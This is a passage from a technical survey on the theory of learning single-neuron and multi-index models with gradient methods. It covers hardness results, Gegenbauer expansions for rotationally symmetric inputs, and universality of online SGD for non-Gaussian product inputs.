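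For ReLU, Frei and colleagues also need the spread condition, and they prove only that the error is at most a constant times √OPT. They don't know whether a better analysis would improve this bound. No efficient method is likely to reach OPT, even with Gaussian inputs. They cite a proof that, for a ReLU unit and arbitrary labels, getting within ε of OPT is as hard as learning sparse parities with noise. In that problem, the label is the product of a few unknown ±1 coordinates, with some labels flipped. Researchers have long believed it is intractable.

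### Links that are not quite increasing

GELU, an activation used in many language models, decreases slightly for z below about −0.75 and increases above that. *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (Wu, 2022) extends the argument to links that increase for z > 0 but may decrease for some negative z. The decreasing part adds negative terms to the average, and a bound on the inputs' second moments limits the size of these terms. If the inputs are also spread out and the link's increasing part is steep enough to outweigh its decreasing part, gradient flow converges with probability close to 1/2.

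The constants in the theorem don't support Wu's claim that GELU meets this condition when the inputs are Gaussian. They require γ² to be almost 600 times ζ², where γ is a slope on the positive side and ζ² is the largest product of an upward slope on the positive side and a downward slope on the negative side. GELU's steepest slope is 1.13 and its ζ² is about 0.146, so its γ² is at most 9 times its ζ². Wu's separate analysis for Gaussian inputs does cover GELU.

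### The link to an information exponent of 1

Every nonconstant increasing link has information exponent 1. Its first Hermite coefficient is E[z g(z)] = E[z(g(z) − g(0))], which is positive because z and g(z) − g(0) never have opposite signs. The only property of the Gaussian this argument uses is that z has mean zero. So for any inputs with mean zero, the average of yx has a positive component along θ*, provided the link is not constant on the values θ*·x takes.

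Links that are not increasing can also have exponent 1, but then the signal depends on the input distribution. For g(z) = z³ − 2z, the same average is E[z⁴] − 2. This is 1 if z is Gaussian and −1 if z is ±1 with equal probability, as when θ* points along one axis of the cube. In the second case, a linear fit to the labels points opposite to θ*.

With Gaussian inputs, Wu also drops the requirement that training start with m > 0. When the first Hermite coefficient is non-zero, the pull towards θ* is still positive at m = 0, so it carries a slightly negative overlap through zero, and the chance of failure is exponentially small in d. When that coefficient is zero, about half of all runs can fail. For the link h₂ + h₃, a run that starts with m < 0 ends at m = −2/3, where the loss is 93 per cent of its value at m = 0.

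### Targets that are hard even with Gaussian inputs

The count of about d samples for exponent 1 assumes that the link stays the same as d grows. Consider g(z) = sin(dz) instead. Its first Hermite coefficient is d·e^(−d²/2), so the exponent is 1, but at d = 10 the coefficient is only 2 × 10⁻²¹. With Gaussian inputs, the loss for this link is almost exactly

1 − e^(−d²(1−m)).

At d = 100, the loss of a student 5 degrees from θ* differs from that of a random direction by less than 10⁻¹⁶. At 1 degree, the loss is still 0.78. The loss has no bad local minima on the way to θ*, but it is flat almost everywhere.

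Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, proved that gradient-based methods fail on periodic targets of this kind for a broad class of smooth input distributions, including Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians. Yehudai and Shamir explain that if θ* is a random direction, the variance of the gradient at any fixed θ is of order e^(−d). The gradient is therefore nearly the same for every θ*, and exponentially small noise hides the difference. This failure requires the target to oscillate fast. The link sin(z) is also periodic, but online SGD can learn it easily because its first Hermite coefficient is 0.61.

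Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) prove in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* that every polynomial-time algorithm, not just gradient descent, fails when the labels contain a small amount of noise, also with Gaussian inputs. Their proof assumes that certain problems from cryptography are hard. Without the noise, lattice reduction succeeds for some periodic links.

Networks with several units can be hard even if each unit uses an ordinary increasing activation. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, proved this for standard Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. Their simplest target with ReLU units has four of them:

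max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/√2) + max(0, −(x₁ + x₂)/√2) − max(0, (x₁ − x₂)/√2) − max(0, (x₂ − x₁)/√2).

This equals √2·min(|x₁|, |x₂|), with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. It is a rough version of the product x₁x₂. The general construction uses K = 2^k units to build a similar function of k coordinates, which changes sign whenever any one of them does. Every Hermite term therefore contains all k coordinates, so the function's leap complexity is at least k.

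The learner doesn't know which k of the d coordinates matter. When d = 1,000, 16 units are enough for a function of four unknown coordinates, and there are 41 billion ways to choose those four. The functions for different choices are exactly uncorrelated, so testing one choice gives no information about the others. Goel and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on the squared loss needs about d^(c log K) queries for some constant c > 0. This is polynomial in d if K is fixed, but it grows faster than any polynomial if K grows with d.

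The bound covers gradient descent with approximate population gradients on any network, but not SGD on single examples. SGD can in principle simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, so an unconditional lower bound for SGD would prove that P ≠ NP.

In Goel and colleagues' hard networks, the 16 weight vectors all lie in a four-dimensional space, and a small random change to each would make them linearly independent. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the earlier hardness proofs for specific input distributions no longer apply after such a change. Gaussian inputs don't guarantee that a network is learnable, but these proofs leave open whether typical networks are hard to learn.

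In another of Shamir's hardness results, the target is fixed and the inputs vary. The target is a sum, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, of ReLU units with linearly independent weight vectors. For every such target, any polynomial-time algorithm whose predictions don't change under invertible linear transformations of the inputs fails on some input distribution. Gradient descent has this invariance if the inputs are first whitened, meaning transformed so that their covariance is the identity.

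The proof uses the fact that a linear transformation of the inputs can turn one set of weights into almost any other. An algorithm that learned a single target under all input distributions would therefore learn nearly all targets of this form, which would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. This result doesn't apply to Gaussian inputs, because the proof needs specially constructed ones, but it means that matching the covariance of a standard Gaussian is not enough.

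### Several directions without Gaussian inputs

For targets that depend on several directions, two papers from 2026 replace the Gaussian assumption with weaker ones. Both construct special-purpose algorithms for targets with discrete labels, mostly binary, and neither analyses gradient descent or the training of a neural network. One example of such a target is an intersection of halfspaces, where the label is +1 if the input lies on a specified side of each of several hyperplanes and −1 otherwise.

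Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners*, assume that the logarithm of the input density is concave. Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex sets satisfy this, and the learner doesn't need to know the distribution. For the class of functions of a fixed number of halfspaces, their algorithm has error at most (1 + c)·opt + ε for any chosen c > 0, where opt is the error of the best function in the class. The number of samples is polynomial in d and 1/ε. Before this, even for two halfspaces and clean labels, the only known general method needed d raised to an exponent that grew exponentially with a power of 1/ε.

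The algorithm uses boosting, which combines many weak classifiers and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The reweighted inputs are no longer log-concave, so the algorithm cuts the space into convex regions. In most regions, the low-degree moments of the reweighted inputs nearly match those of the original distribution, so a low-degree polynomial does better than chance there.

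Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, use a similar partition to make Gaussian bounds apply to non-Gaussian inputs. They assume that events that are very rare under a standard Gaussian P are also rare under the input distribution Q:

Q(E) ≤ (1/σ)·P(E)^(1/q) for every event E.

The algorithm cuts the space into cells that are thin in a few directions and unrestricted in all the others. In cells that together contain almost all the inputs, the low-degree moments in the unrestricted directions are close to Gaussian. The target hardly changes across the thin directions, so the learner can treat it as constant along them and use Gaussian approximation bounds for the other directions. The number of cells doesn't depend on d.

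For functions of k halfspaces, this reduces the power of d from exponential in (k/c)⁴ to about k⁵/c⁴. The power is still 512 for k = 2 and c = 1/2, before constants and logarithms, so the improvement is theoretical. Statistical query algorithms need a power that grows like 1/c² even for a single halfspace with exactly Gaussian inputs.

The condition on Q allows Gaussian inputs with a shifted mean μ, with q = 2 and σ = e^(−|μ|²/2). A shift of length 1 gives σ = 0.61, but a shift of 1 in every coordinate gives σ = e^(−d/2), which makes the bounds on running time and samples useless. Coin-flip inputs don't satisfy the condition for any q and σ, because the corners of the cube have probability zero under a Gaussian.

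## What if the inputs are only rotationally symmetric?

For links that are not increasing, the Gaussian theory relies on rotational symmetry and on projections being exactly Gaussian. Suppose the inputs keep the symmetry but their projections can have another shape. Every such input has the form

x = r z,

where z is a uniformly random point on the unit sphere and r is a random length, independent of z. Only the distribution of r distinguishes one rotationally symmetric distribution from another. For standard Gaussian inputs, r is close to √d with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so at d = 1,000 the lengths vary by about 2 per cent. Inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius √d all have the same length, while the lengths in a blend of wide and narrow Gaussians vary a lot.

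### Gegenbauer polynomials

Rotational symmetry still makes the loss a function of the overlap m alone, but it is no longer a sum of powers of m.

The projection t = θ·z is one coordinate of a random point on the sphere, and its density is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) between −1 and 1. The Gegenbauer polynomials P_0, P_1, P_2, … are orthogonal under this density, just as the Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the Gaussian. To construct P_k, take t^k, subtract the combination of lower powers that makes the result uncorrelated with all of them, and rescale it so that P_k(1) = 1. This gives

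P_1(t) = t

P_2(t) = (dt² − 1)/(d − 1)

P_3(t) = ((d+2)t³ − 3t)/(d − 1)

P_4(t) = ((d+2)(d+4)t⁴ − 6(d+2)t² + 3)/(d² − 1).

Now fix the value of θ*·z and average P_k(θ·z) over all points z on the sphere with that value. The result is P_k(m) P_k(θ*·z). So terms of different degree do not interact, and the overlap enters through P_k(m), where Gaussian inputs would give m^k. For an input of length r, the link acts on t as g(rt). Let c_k(r) be the degree-k coefficient of g(rt), using polynomials rescaled to have average square 1. The loss that Bruna and colleagues derive is then

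L = 2 Σ_k E[c_k(r)²] (1 − P_k(m)).

For inputs on the sphere, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) proves that P_k(m) approaches m^k for every m as d grows. The Gaussian formula is therefore nearly right once m no longer shrinks with d, but it can be badly wrong at the start of training. For example, if m = a/√d, then m⁴ = a⁴/d², but P_4(m) is about (a⁴ − 6a² + 3)/d². The extra terms are of the same order in d as the main one.

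### Starting points that lead nowhere

When the inputs lie on the sphere and the link's only term has degree 4, the loss is a constant minus a multiple of P_4(m), where m is the overlap. As m rises from zero, P_4(m) falls to its lowest point at m = √(3/(d+4)), then rises towards 1. Gradient descent that starts below this point therefore pushes m back to zero, where it stays. At d = 50, the lowest point is at m = 0.236, and a typical random start has m of about 0.14.

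Bruna and colleagues ran this experiment with inputs uniform on the sphere and P_4 as the link. Random starts rarely recovered θ*, but runs that started at m = 0.4 usually did. With a degree-2 link, the student found θ* quickly because P_2(m) increases for all m > 0. Bruna and colleagues mark the boundary at the largest root of P_4 and note that the loss decreases steadily beyond it. At d = 50 this root is about 0.31, but the boundary could be lower because the loss already decreases beyond the turning point at 0.236. About 10 per cent of random starts lie beyond the turning point and 2 per cent beyond the root.

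Both the turning point and a typical starting overlap shrink like 1/√d, so the odds of a good start do not vanish as d grows. For a link with only a degree-s term, the turning point times √d tends to the largest root of He_(s−1). If we ignore the noise in SGD, this limit gives the odds below for large d. For even s, the odds include starts with negative overlap, because −θ* fits the labels equally well.

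| Degree s | Turning point times √d | Random starts beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | all |
| 3 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 8% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 6 | 2.86 | 0.4% |

Gaussian inputs with the link He_4 have no such trap, because their lengths vary slightly. At d = 1,000,

m⁴ = 0.994 P_4(m) + 0.006 P_2(m) + a tiny constant.

The P_2 term comes almost entirely from the 2 per cent variation in length. The term is small, but near m = 0 it is just large enough to cancel the wrong slope of P_4.

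### When the Gaussian sample counts carry over

To turn this picture into a theorem, Bruna and colleagues define local polynomial growth. A loss has this property with order s and scale b if, for every overlap m ≥ b, the pull towards θ* is at least

C(1 − m)(m − b)^(s−1)

for some constant C > 0. Gaussian inputs satisfy it with b = 0, and s is then the information exponent. For rotationally symmetric inputs, the theorem gives b = 2√(s/d), where s is now the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the link has a non-zero coefficient under the actual distribution of the projections. It requires only that the length of the input and the slope of the link have finite fourth moments.

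The proof uses the fact that P_s and all its derivatives are positive beyond the largest root of P_s, which is below 2√(s/d). Polynomials P_j of higher degree can still decrease there. Most of the proof shows that these decreases are small, because the dips of P_j become very shallow as j grows.

Once m is at least 2b, m − b is at least m/2, so the pull is at least a fixed fraction of m^(s−1), as in the Gaussian case. The rest of the Gaussian argument then applies, and online SGD finds θ* with about as many samples as it needs for Gaussian inputs.

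The theorem assumes a starting overlap of at least 5b, or 10√(s/d). When d is large, the probability of such a start is tiny and does not depend on d. For s = 3 it is about 10⁻⁶⁷, and if d is below 1,200 the required overlap exceeds 1/2. The odds in the table are a better guide to practice. At s = 4, about one run in twelve starts beyond the turning point, so training from a few dozen random starts and keeping the run with the lowest error should work.

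The Gaussian sample counts apply when s is defined as the lowest degree whose coefficient does not shrink as d grows, a condition stated explicitly in a more detailed version of the theorem. For example, on the sphere the link He_4 has a degree-2 part, −(24/(d+4))(z² − 1), where z = θ*·x, so its lowest degree is 2. At a random start, the pull from this part is smaller than the degree-4 pull by a factor of order d, so for large d training behaves as if the lowest degree were 4.

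### Inputs whose lengths vary a lot

Larger variation in length can make a target much easier than the Gaussian theory predicts. Suppose each input is Gaussian with variance ρ in every direction, where ρ is 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability. These inputs are isotropic and rotationally symmetric. For a given ρ, the degree-2 part of the link He_4 is 6ρ(ρ − 1)He_2, which vanishes only at ρ = 1. Averaging the two Gaussian losses gives

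L = 45(1 − m²) + 123(1 − m⁴).

The information exponent drops from 4 to 2, and there is no trap near m = 0. At d = 1,000, online SGD needs at most about d(log d)² ≈ 48,000 samples, ignoring constants, rather than a billion. The lengths of photographs with very different contrasts vary in this way, although photographs are not rotationally symmetric.

### A competition between degrees

*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of samples and the computing time that efficient algorithms need for any rotationally symmetric inputs. The results cover algorithms that transform the label arbitrarily, and labels that depend on the length r as well as on the projection.

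For each degree ℓ, let S_ℓ measure how much the label and the length together reveal about the degree-ℓ part of θ*·z. Precisely, S_ℓ is the average square of E[Q_ℓ(θ*·z) | y, r], where Q_ℓ is P_ℓ rescaled to have average square 1. It lies between 0 and 1 and can shrink as d grows. The lower bounds, up to constants, are

samples ≥ the smallest value of d^(ℓ/2)/S_ℓ over all ℓ

time ≥ the smallest value of d^ℓ/S_ℓ over all ℓ.

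Higher degrees take more samples and time to search because there are about d^ℓ independent polynomials of degree ℓ on the sphere, but low degrees may contain almost no signal. Degree ℓ = 1 still requires at least d samples and d² time. Like the lower bound for Gaussian inputs, the sample bound extends to all polynomial-time algorithms only under a conjecture. The time bound covers statistical query algorithms and relies on a heuristic conversion from queries to running time.

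Joshi and colleagues give an algorithm for each degree. For ℓ = 1, it averages the input directions z, each weighted by a function of the input's label and length. For ℓ = 2, it averages the matrices zzᵀ in the same way and takes the top eigenvector of the average. The ℓ = 2 algorithm needs about d/S_2 samples and d²/S_2 time, up to logarithmic factors, so it nearly meets both bounds.

For ℓ ≥ 3, online SGD with transformed labels and Q_ℓ as the student's link takes d^ℓ/S_ℓ time, which is the best possible for that degree, but it uses d^(ℓ−1)/S_ℓ samples. Tensor unfolding needs only d^(ℓ/2)/S_ℓ samples. For each example, it forms a table of all products of ℓ coordinates of z and removes the lower-degree parts. It then takes a weighted average of these tables, which is approximately proportional to the same table for θ*. The algorithm rearranges the d^ℓ entries of the average into a matrix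 that is as square as possible. The top singular vector of this matrix contains products of coordinates of θ*, from which the algorithm extracts θ*. For even ℓ, tensor unfolding also meets the time bound up to logarithms. For odd ℓ, it takes about √d times longer, and nobody knows whether one algorithm can meet both the sample and time bounds.

The degree that minimises the number of samples can differ from the degree that minimises the time. In an example by Joshi and colleagues, all inputs have the same length and the labels come from two models with the same θ*. A fraction d⁻² of the labels comes from a model with generative exponent 4, and the rest come from a model with exponent 10. The signal at degree 10 is strong, so tensor unfolding needs d⁵ samples and d¹⁰ time. The signal at degree 4 is only about d⁻⁴, because S_ℓ is a square and only a fraction d⁻² of the labels contributes to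 it. Tensor unfolding then needs d⁶ samples but only d⁸ time. Joshi and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm achieves both d⁵ samples and d⁸ time. The example is artificial, but this trade-off cannot occur in a single-index model with Gaussian inputs, where one algorithm always achieves the best sample count and, up to a logarithm, the best time.

### Why the length of a Gaussian input matters

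With Gaussian inputs and generative exponent s* > 1, S_ℓ is about d^(−(s*−ℓ)/2) for every ℓ ≤ s* with the same parity as s*. The number of samples needed is d^(s*/2) for all of these degrees. The time bound is d^((s*+ℓ)/2), so the best choice is ℓ = 1 or 2, which gives d^(s*/2+1) up to a logarithm.

Now suppose the algorithm sees only the label and the direction z, because someone has normalised every input to length 1, as is common in practice. The signal at lower degrees weakens to d^(−(s*−ℓ)), and every method needs at least about d^(s*) time. These are the costs for s* = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms:

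| Degree ℓ | Samples with the length | Time with the length | Samples without it | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d² | d³ | d³ | d⁴ |
| 4 | d² | d⁴ | d² | d⁴ |

At d = 1,000, discarding the length raises the best time from a billion operations to a trillion.

This is surprising, since the length is independent of θ* and varies by only 2 per cent. The link z²e^(−z²), which has s* = 4, shows how it helps. For Gaussian inputs, the average of y xxᵀ is exactly 0.192 times the identity matrix, so it contains no information about θ*. But the average of y(|x|² − d − 4) xxᵀ is

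−0.385 I − 0.257 θ*θ*ᵀ,

whose lowest eigenvector is θ*. The label depends on θ*·x, a large θ*·x slightly increases |x|², and the extra factor picks up this connection. The factor has size about √d, so the noise in an average over n examples is about d/√n, and about d² samples are enough. If every input has the same length, the factor is a constant and the second average is no more useful than the first.

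Joshi and colleagues argue informally that online SGD gains almost nothing from the length, because it would make essentially the same progress if the student saw each input with an independently drawn length. They compare the losses with original and independent lengths only once m exceeds a constant multiple of 1/√d. Closer to zero the losses differ, because drawing the lengths independently removes most of the P_2 term that fills the trap. SGD's running time of d^(s*) is therefore the best possible for a method that uses only directions.

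Smoothing the loss does use the length of the inputs, because it damps the high-degree terms so that the degree-1 and degree-2 terms dominate. When the inputs are normalised to equal length, those terms are too weak, and Joshi and colleagues note that smoothing then needs d^(s*−1) samples, no better than plain SGD. So for such inputs the Gaussian sample count still holds for plain SGD, given a good start, but not for smoothing. Tensor unfolding still needs only d^(s*/2) samples, but it takes much longer to run.

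### Several directions

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) extends these results to targets that depend on several projections of a rotationally symmetric input. Its algorithm finds the directions in stages. After finding some, it treats the projections onto them as extra labels, removes those components from z and rescales the remainder to length 1. The rescaled remainder is uniformly distributed on a lower-dimensional sphere, so finding the other directions is a smaller problem of the same kind.

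Learning everything takes as many samples and as much time as the hardest stage. The leap complexity therefore has two versions, one for samples and one for time, and they can favour finding the directions in different orders. In one of the paper's examples, the label is usually the sign of a product of eight projections, but with probability d^(−3/2) it is the sign of a product of four. The two products share two directions, and there is a little noise. Finding the eight directions first takes d⁴ samples and d⁸ time, up to logarithms. Finding the four first takes d⁵ samples but only d⁷ time, because the label then depends on only six unknown directions.

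When the target depends on several directions, such conflicts can arise even for Gaussian inputs. A product of projections such as z₁z₂z₃z₄ has degree exactly 4 on the sphere, and using the length of x cannot reduce it to degree 2. Methods that work only at degrees 1 and 2, including smoothing, therefore fail on it.

The algorithm comes close to both lower bounds but does not always meet them. If the hardest stage uses an odd degree, the running time can exceed its lower bound by a factor of about √d, and if that stage uses degree 1, the number of samples can exceed its lower bound by the same factor. Like the single-index results, the algorithm also assumes that the learner knows how the label depends on the projections.

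### What symmetry rules out

Rotational symmetry is a strong restriction because it requires the input's projections onto all unit vectors to have the same distribution. In a photograph, the difference between two neighbouring pixels would, after rescaling, need the same distribution as a random weighted sum of all the pixels. Symmetry excludes inputs with a non-zero mean or correlated coordinates, and every product distribution except the Gaussian. It also makes all directions equally hard to find, unlike in phase retrieval with coin-flip inputs, and means that the inputs without their labels contain no information about θ*. Bruna and colleagues have some results without symmetry, but these are weaker.

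Even the shapes of the projections are restricted. They cannot be skewed, because −x has the same distribution as x. If the inputs are isotropic, the excess kurtosis of every projection is

3E[r⁴]/(d(d+2)) − 3,

which is never below −6/(d+2), the value for the sphere. At d = 1,000 this minimum is −0.006, while a single coin flip has an excess kurtosis of −2. So in high dimension, rotationally symmetric inputs can have projections with heavier tails than a Gaussian, but not noticeably lighter ones.

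## What if the input coordinates are independent but not Gaussian?

With product inputs such as coin flips, the loss depends on both the overlap m and how θ and θ* lie relative to the coordinate axes. This second dependence is weak for delocalized vectors, but training could in principle move θ from its delocalized start towards an axis. Gheissari and Jagannath proved that online SGD keeps θ delocalized for long enough that the overlaps follow the same limiting curve as with Gaussian inputs.

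### The quadratic link, worked out

In phase retrieval, the κ4 term in the loss comes from counting pairs of indices. Let the inputs follow an isotropic product distribution whose coordinates all have excess kurtosis κ4, and write aᵢ and bᵢ for the entries of θ and θ*, u = θ·x and v = θ*·x. Then

E[u²v²] = Σ aᵢaⱼbₖbₗ E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ],

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The average on the right is zero whenever an index appears only once, so the indices must form two pairs or all be equal. The three ways of pairing them contribute 1, m² and m². This count includes each term aᵢ²bᵢ² three times, which is correct for a Gaussian coordinate, whose fourth moment is 3. In general the fourth moment is 3 + κ4, so

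E[u²v²] = 1 + 2m² + κ4 Σᵢ aᵢ²bᵢ².

Setting θ* = θ gives E[u⁴] = 3 + κ4 Σᵢ aᵢ⁴, and v has the same formula with bᵢ in place of aᵢ. The loss is E[u⁴] + E[v⁴] − 2E[u²v²], which gives

L(θ) = 4(1 − m²) + κ4 Σᵢ (aᵢ² − bᵢ²)².

For two independent random directions, the sum is about 4/d. With coin-flip coordinates (κ4 = −2) and d = 1,000, the first term is about 4 and the second is about −0.008.

Now let θ point along the first axis and θ* along the second. The overlap is zero and the sum is 2, so L = 4 + 2κ4, which is 4 for Gaussian inputs and 0 for coin flips. With coin flips, the student makes no errors even though it is perpendicular to the true direction, because x₁² and x₂² both equal 1 on every input.

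### The universal curve

Gheissari and Jagannath study online SGD with step size c/d, without rescaling θ to length one. Each input is the mean of one of a fixed number of classes plus noise, whose coordinates are drawn independently from one mean-zero distribution. The loss depends on the input only through its projections onto a fixed number of directions, which are the student's weight vectors and any true directions. It can also depend on second-layer weights and a label.

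Let d grow, with the number of steps proportional to d. The overlaps, the squared lengths and the second-layer weights then converge to the solution of a differential equation, and that equation depends on the noise distribution only through its variance. The theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is smooth, and its derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial.
- The noise has enough finite moments. Logistic regression needs 24 and phase retrieval needs 84, numbers that Gheissari and Jagannath did not try to minimise. Coin flips, uniform variables and Laplace variables have finite moments of every order.
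- Every entry of the starting weights, the true directions and the class means has size at most d^(−1/2+ζ), for some fixed ζ < 1/8. Random starts satisfy this with probability close to 1.

For phase retrieval, the equation involves m = θ·θ* and R = |θ|². Taking Gaussian averages gives

dm/dt = 12m(1 − R)

dR/dt = 8R + 16m² − 24R² + 48c(5R³ − 2R² + R − 8Rm² + 4m²),

where one unit of time is d/c steps. The terms with c come from the squared length of the gradient, and they disappear if the step size is much smaller than 1/d. In that case a random start of length one first shrinks to R = 1/3, and m then grows at the rate 8m, as it does when SGD rescales θ.

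With a non-Gaussian product distribution, the equation for m has the extra term 4κ4 Σᵢ(aᵢbᵢ³ − aᵢ³bᵢ). If all entries of a and b have size about 1/√d, this term is at most of order 1/d. The population loss still depends on the input distribution at any finite d, and this dependence disappears only as d → ∞.

The comparison with Gaussian inputs works class by class. For an isotropic mixture of Gaussians with variances 1/2 and 3/2, the phase-retrieval loss is 5(1 − m²) at every d. A single Gaussian with the same covariance gives 4(1 − m²) instead, so the correct Gaussian model for these inputs has the same two classes.

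Gheissari and Jagannath apply the theorem to several standard problems, including logistic regression on a mixture of classes and classification of an XOR mixture. The XOR mixture has four means, μ, −μ, ν and −ν, with the first two in one class and the last two in the other. No single hyperplane separates these classes, so the student is a two-layer network with a fixed number of hidden units. Its activation can be the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent or a smoothed version of ReLU. The theorem also covers single-index and multi-index models, including the case where a two-layer network must learn both the link function and the directions.

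If the link has information exponent 1, online SGD learns with a number of samples proportional to d, so the universal curve describes the whole run. If the exponent is 2 or more, the limiting overlap stays at zero from a random start, so the curve is informative only if training starts with an overlap that does not shrink with d.

### Why the proof works

Over a number of steps proportional to d, the random errors in SGD's steps largely cancel. So we only need to compare the average changes in the overlaps, which have the form E[f(θ·x, θ*·x)] for smooth functions f.

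The comparison replaces the coordinates of x by Gaussian ones, one at a time. Replacing xⱼ changes the projection θ·x only through the term aⱼxⱼ, which is small. Expand f in powers of this term. The parts of order zero, one and two have the same average before and after the replacement, because xⱼ is independent of the other coordinates and its mean and variance match those of the Gaussian. What remains is a third-order error of size |aⱼ|³. Adding up all d replacements gives a total error of at most a constant times

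Σⱼ |aⱼ|³,

plus the same sum for θ*. For a random unit vector the sum is about 1.6/√d, or 0.016 at d = 10,000. For a vector along an axis it is 1. If the input distribution is symmetric, the third-order parts match too, and the error is of order Σⱼ aⱼ⁴, which is about 3/d for a random vector. This agrees with the exact phase-retrieval formula.

The hardest part of the proof is then showing that θ stays delocalized. The gradient's i-th entry is the average of the product of xᵢ and a function of the projections. Since xᵢ affects the projections only through aᵢxᵢ and bᵢxᵢ, that average is at most a constant times the larger of |aᵢ| and |bᵢ|, plus a small error. The systematic part of the gradient therefore multiplies an entry by at most a constant factor during a fixed time. The random part changes each entry by about 1/d at each step, with a random sign, so after d steps these changes add up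 to about 1/√d, which is no more than the entries' original size.

With d entries, however, one might get an unusually large random push. To rule this out, Gheissari and Jagannath bound the tenth moment of the accumulated noise. The chance that the noise in a given entry exceeds d^(−1/2+ζ) is then about d^(−10ζ), so with high probability all d entries stay below this level if ζ is larger than 1/10. Their estimate of the systematic part works only for ζ up to 1/8, which leaves a narrow range of usable ζ. The proof concludes that no entry exceeds d^(−3/8).

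This guarantee is weak in moderate dimensions. If entries were as large as d^(−3/8), the bound on the central-limit error would be d^(−1/8), which is 0.32 at d = 10,000. The error is much smaller for weights that stay close to random.

Finally, the proof starts a Gaussian run and a non-Gaussian run from the same weights. The gap between their overlaps can compound, so after time T it is at most the central-limit error times e^(CT). For any fixed T, this bound vanishes as d grows. If T grows like log d, e^(CT) is a power of d and can cancel the decrease in the central-limit error. Escaping from m ≈ 1/√d takes time of order log d when the information exponent is 2, so the theorem does not cover the escape.

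### Gaussian projections during training

In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) conjectured that the weighted sums inside a network stay Gaussian during training, for inputs much more realistic than coin flips. In their setup, a generative network turns Gaussian noise into an input such as an image, and a teacher network computes the label from the noise. A student network is then trained on these examples. Their Deep Gaussian Equivalence Conjecture is that the student's and teacher's weighted sums become jointly Gaussian in high dimension, even though the student's weights depend on the training data. The test error would then depend only on the second-layer weights and a few covariances.

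Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for one-layer generators, which gives conditions on the weights of the student, teacher and generator under which the sums are close to Gaussian. Their equations for online SGD also matched simulations with image generators trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

Gheissari and Jagannath proved the conjecture's online SGD version for their class mixtures. At every step up to εd log d, for some small constant ε, the student's weighted sums on a fresh input have nearly the same distribution as if the input's noise were Gaussian. This holds only while the weights stay within a ball of fixed radius, because such general losses can make the weights grow without bound. A penalty on large weights, combined with stronger limits on how fast the loss grows, prevents that growth.

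The proof requires the noise coordinates to be independent. A generator's outputs have dependent coordinates, so this result does not settle the conjecture in its original setting.

### Starts and targets that lie near an axis

The universality fails without delocalization, and phase retrieval again gives an example. Gheissari and Jagannath take θ* = (1, …, 1)/√d and start the student at θ = (1, 0, …, 0). This start has overlap m = 1/√d and R = 1, so it looks like a random start in m and R.

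With Gaussian inputs, R initially changes at the rate −16 + 192c. With coin flips, u² is always 1 and the rate is 32c. For small step sizes, the Gaussian student starts shrinking immediately, while the coin-flip student barely changes length. The two rates agree only at c = 0.1. Gheissari and Jagannath's general result, which covers any input distribution with finite moments and κ4 ≠ 0, also allows at most one exceptional value of c.

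Sparse targets change the dynamics even from a random start. Suppose θ* has k entries equal to 1/√k and zeros elsewhere, and SGD rescales θ to length one. Differentiating the loss formula shows that, near m = 0,

dm/dt ≈ (8 + 4κ4/k) m.

Relative to Gaussian inputs, the pull towards θ* is therefore multiplied by 1 + κ4/(2k):

| Coordinates in the target, k | Coin flips (κ4 = −2) | Uniform (κ4 = −1.2) | Laplace (κ4 = 3) |
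|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.994 | 1.015 |

Non-Gaussian inputs can help or hurt. If the label depends on one coordinate, heavy-tailed Laplace inputs strengthen the pull by a factor of 2.5, because x₁² varies more than it would for a Gaussian. Inputs that are ±1 with equal probability remove the pull, because x₁² is then constant.

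The theorem requires the target to be spread over far more coordinates than the table suggests is necessary. A target with k equal entries of size 1/√k satisfies the theorem's condition only if k is larger than d^(3/4), which is 1,000 when d = 10,000. In phase retrieval, 100 coordinates bring the pull within 2 per cent of its Gaussian value for all three distributions, whatever d is. The central-limit error from θ* is of order 1/√k, so it would vanish for any k that grows with d. The stricter condition comes from the part of the proof that keeps θ delocalized. A student that learns a sparse target has to become sparse, and the proof doesn't allow for this. The theorem doesn't cover targets that depend on only a few coordinates, such as a label determined by three columns of a spreadsheet.

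### Does SGD avoid sparse points?

Two years before the universality theorem, Bruna and colleagues had reached a similar picture by comparing losses, without following the trajectory. For smooth links with bounded derivatives and product inputs with light tails, they proved that

|L(θ) − ℓ(m)| ≤ C(‖θ‖₄² + ‖θ*‖₄²),

where ℓ(m) is the Gaussian loss and ‖θ‖₄² is the square root of Σᵢ aᵢ⁴. This quantity is about √(3/d) for a random direction and 1 for an axis. It is never smaller than Σᵢ|aᵢ|³ when θ has length one, so the two papers measure distance from the Gaussian case in almost the same way. A similar bound holds for the pull towards θ*.

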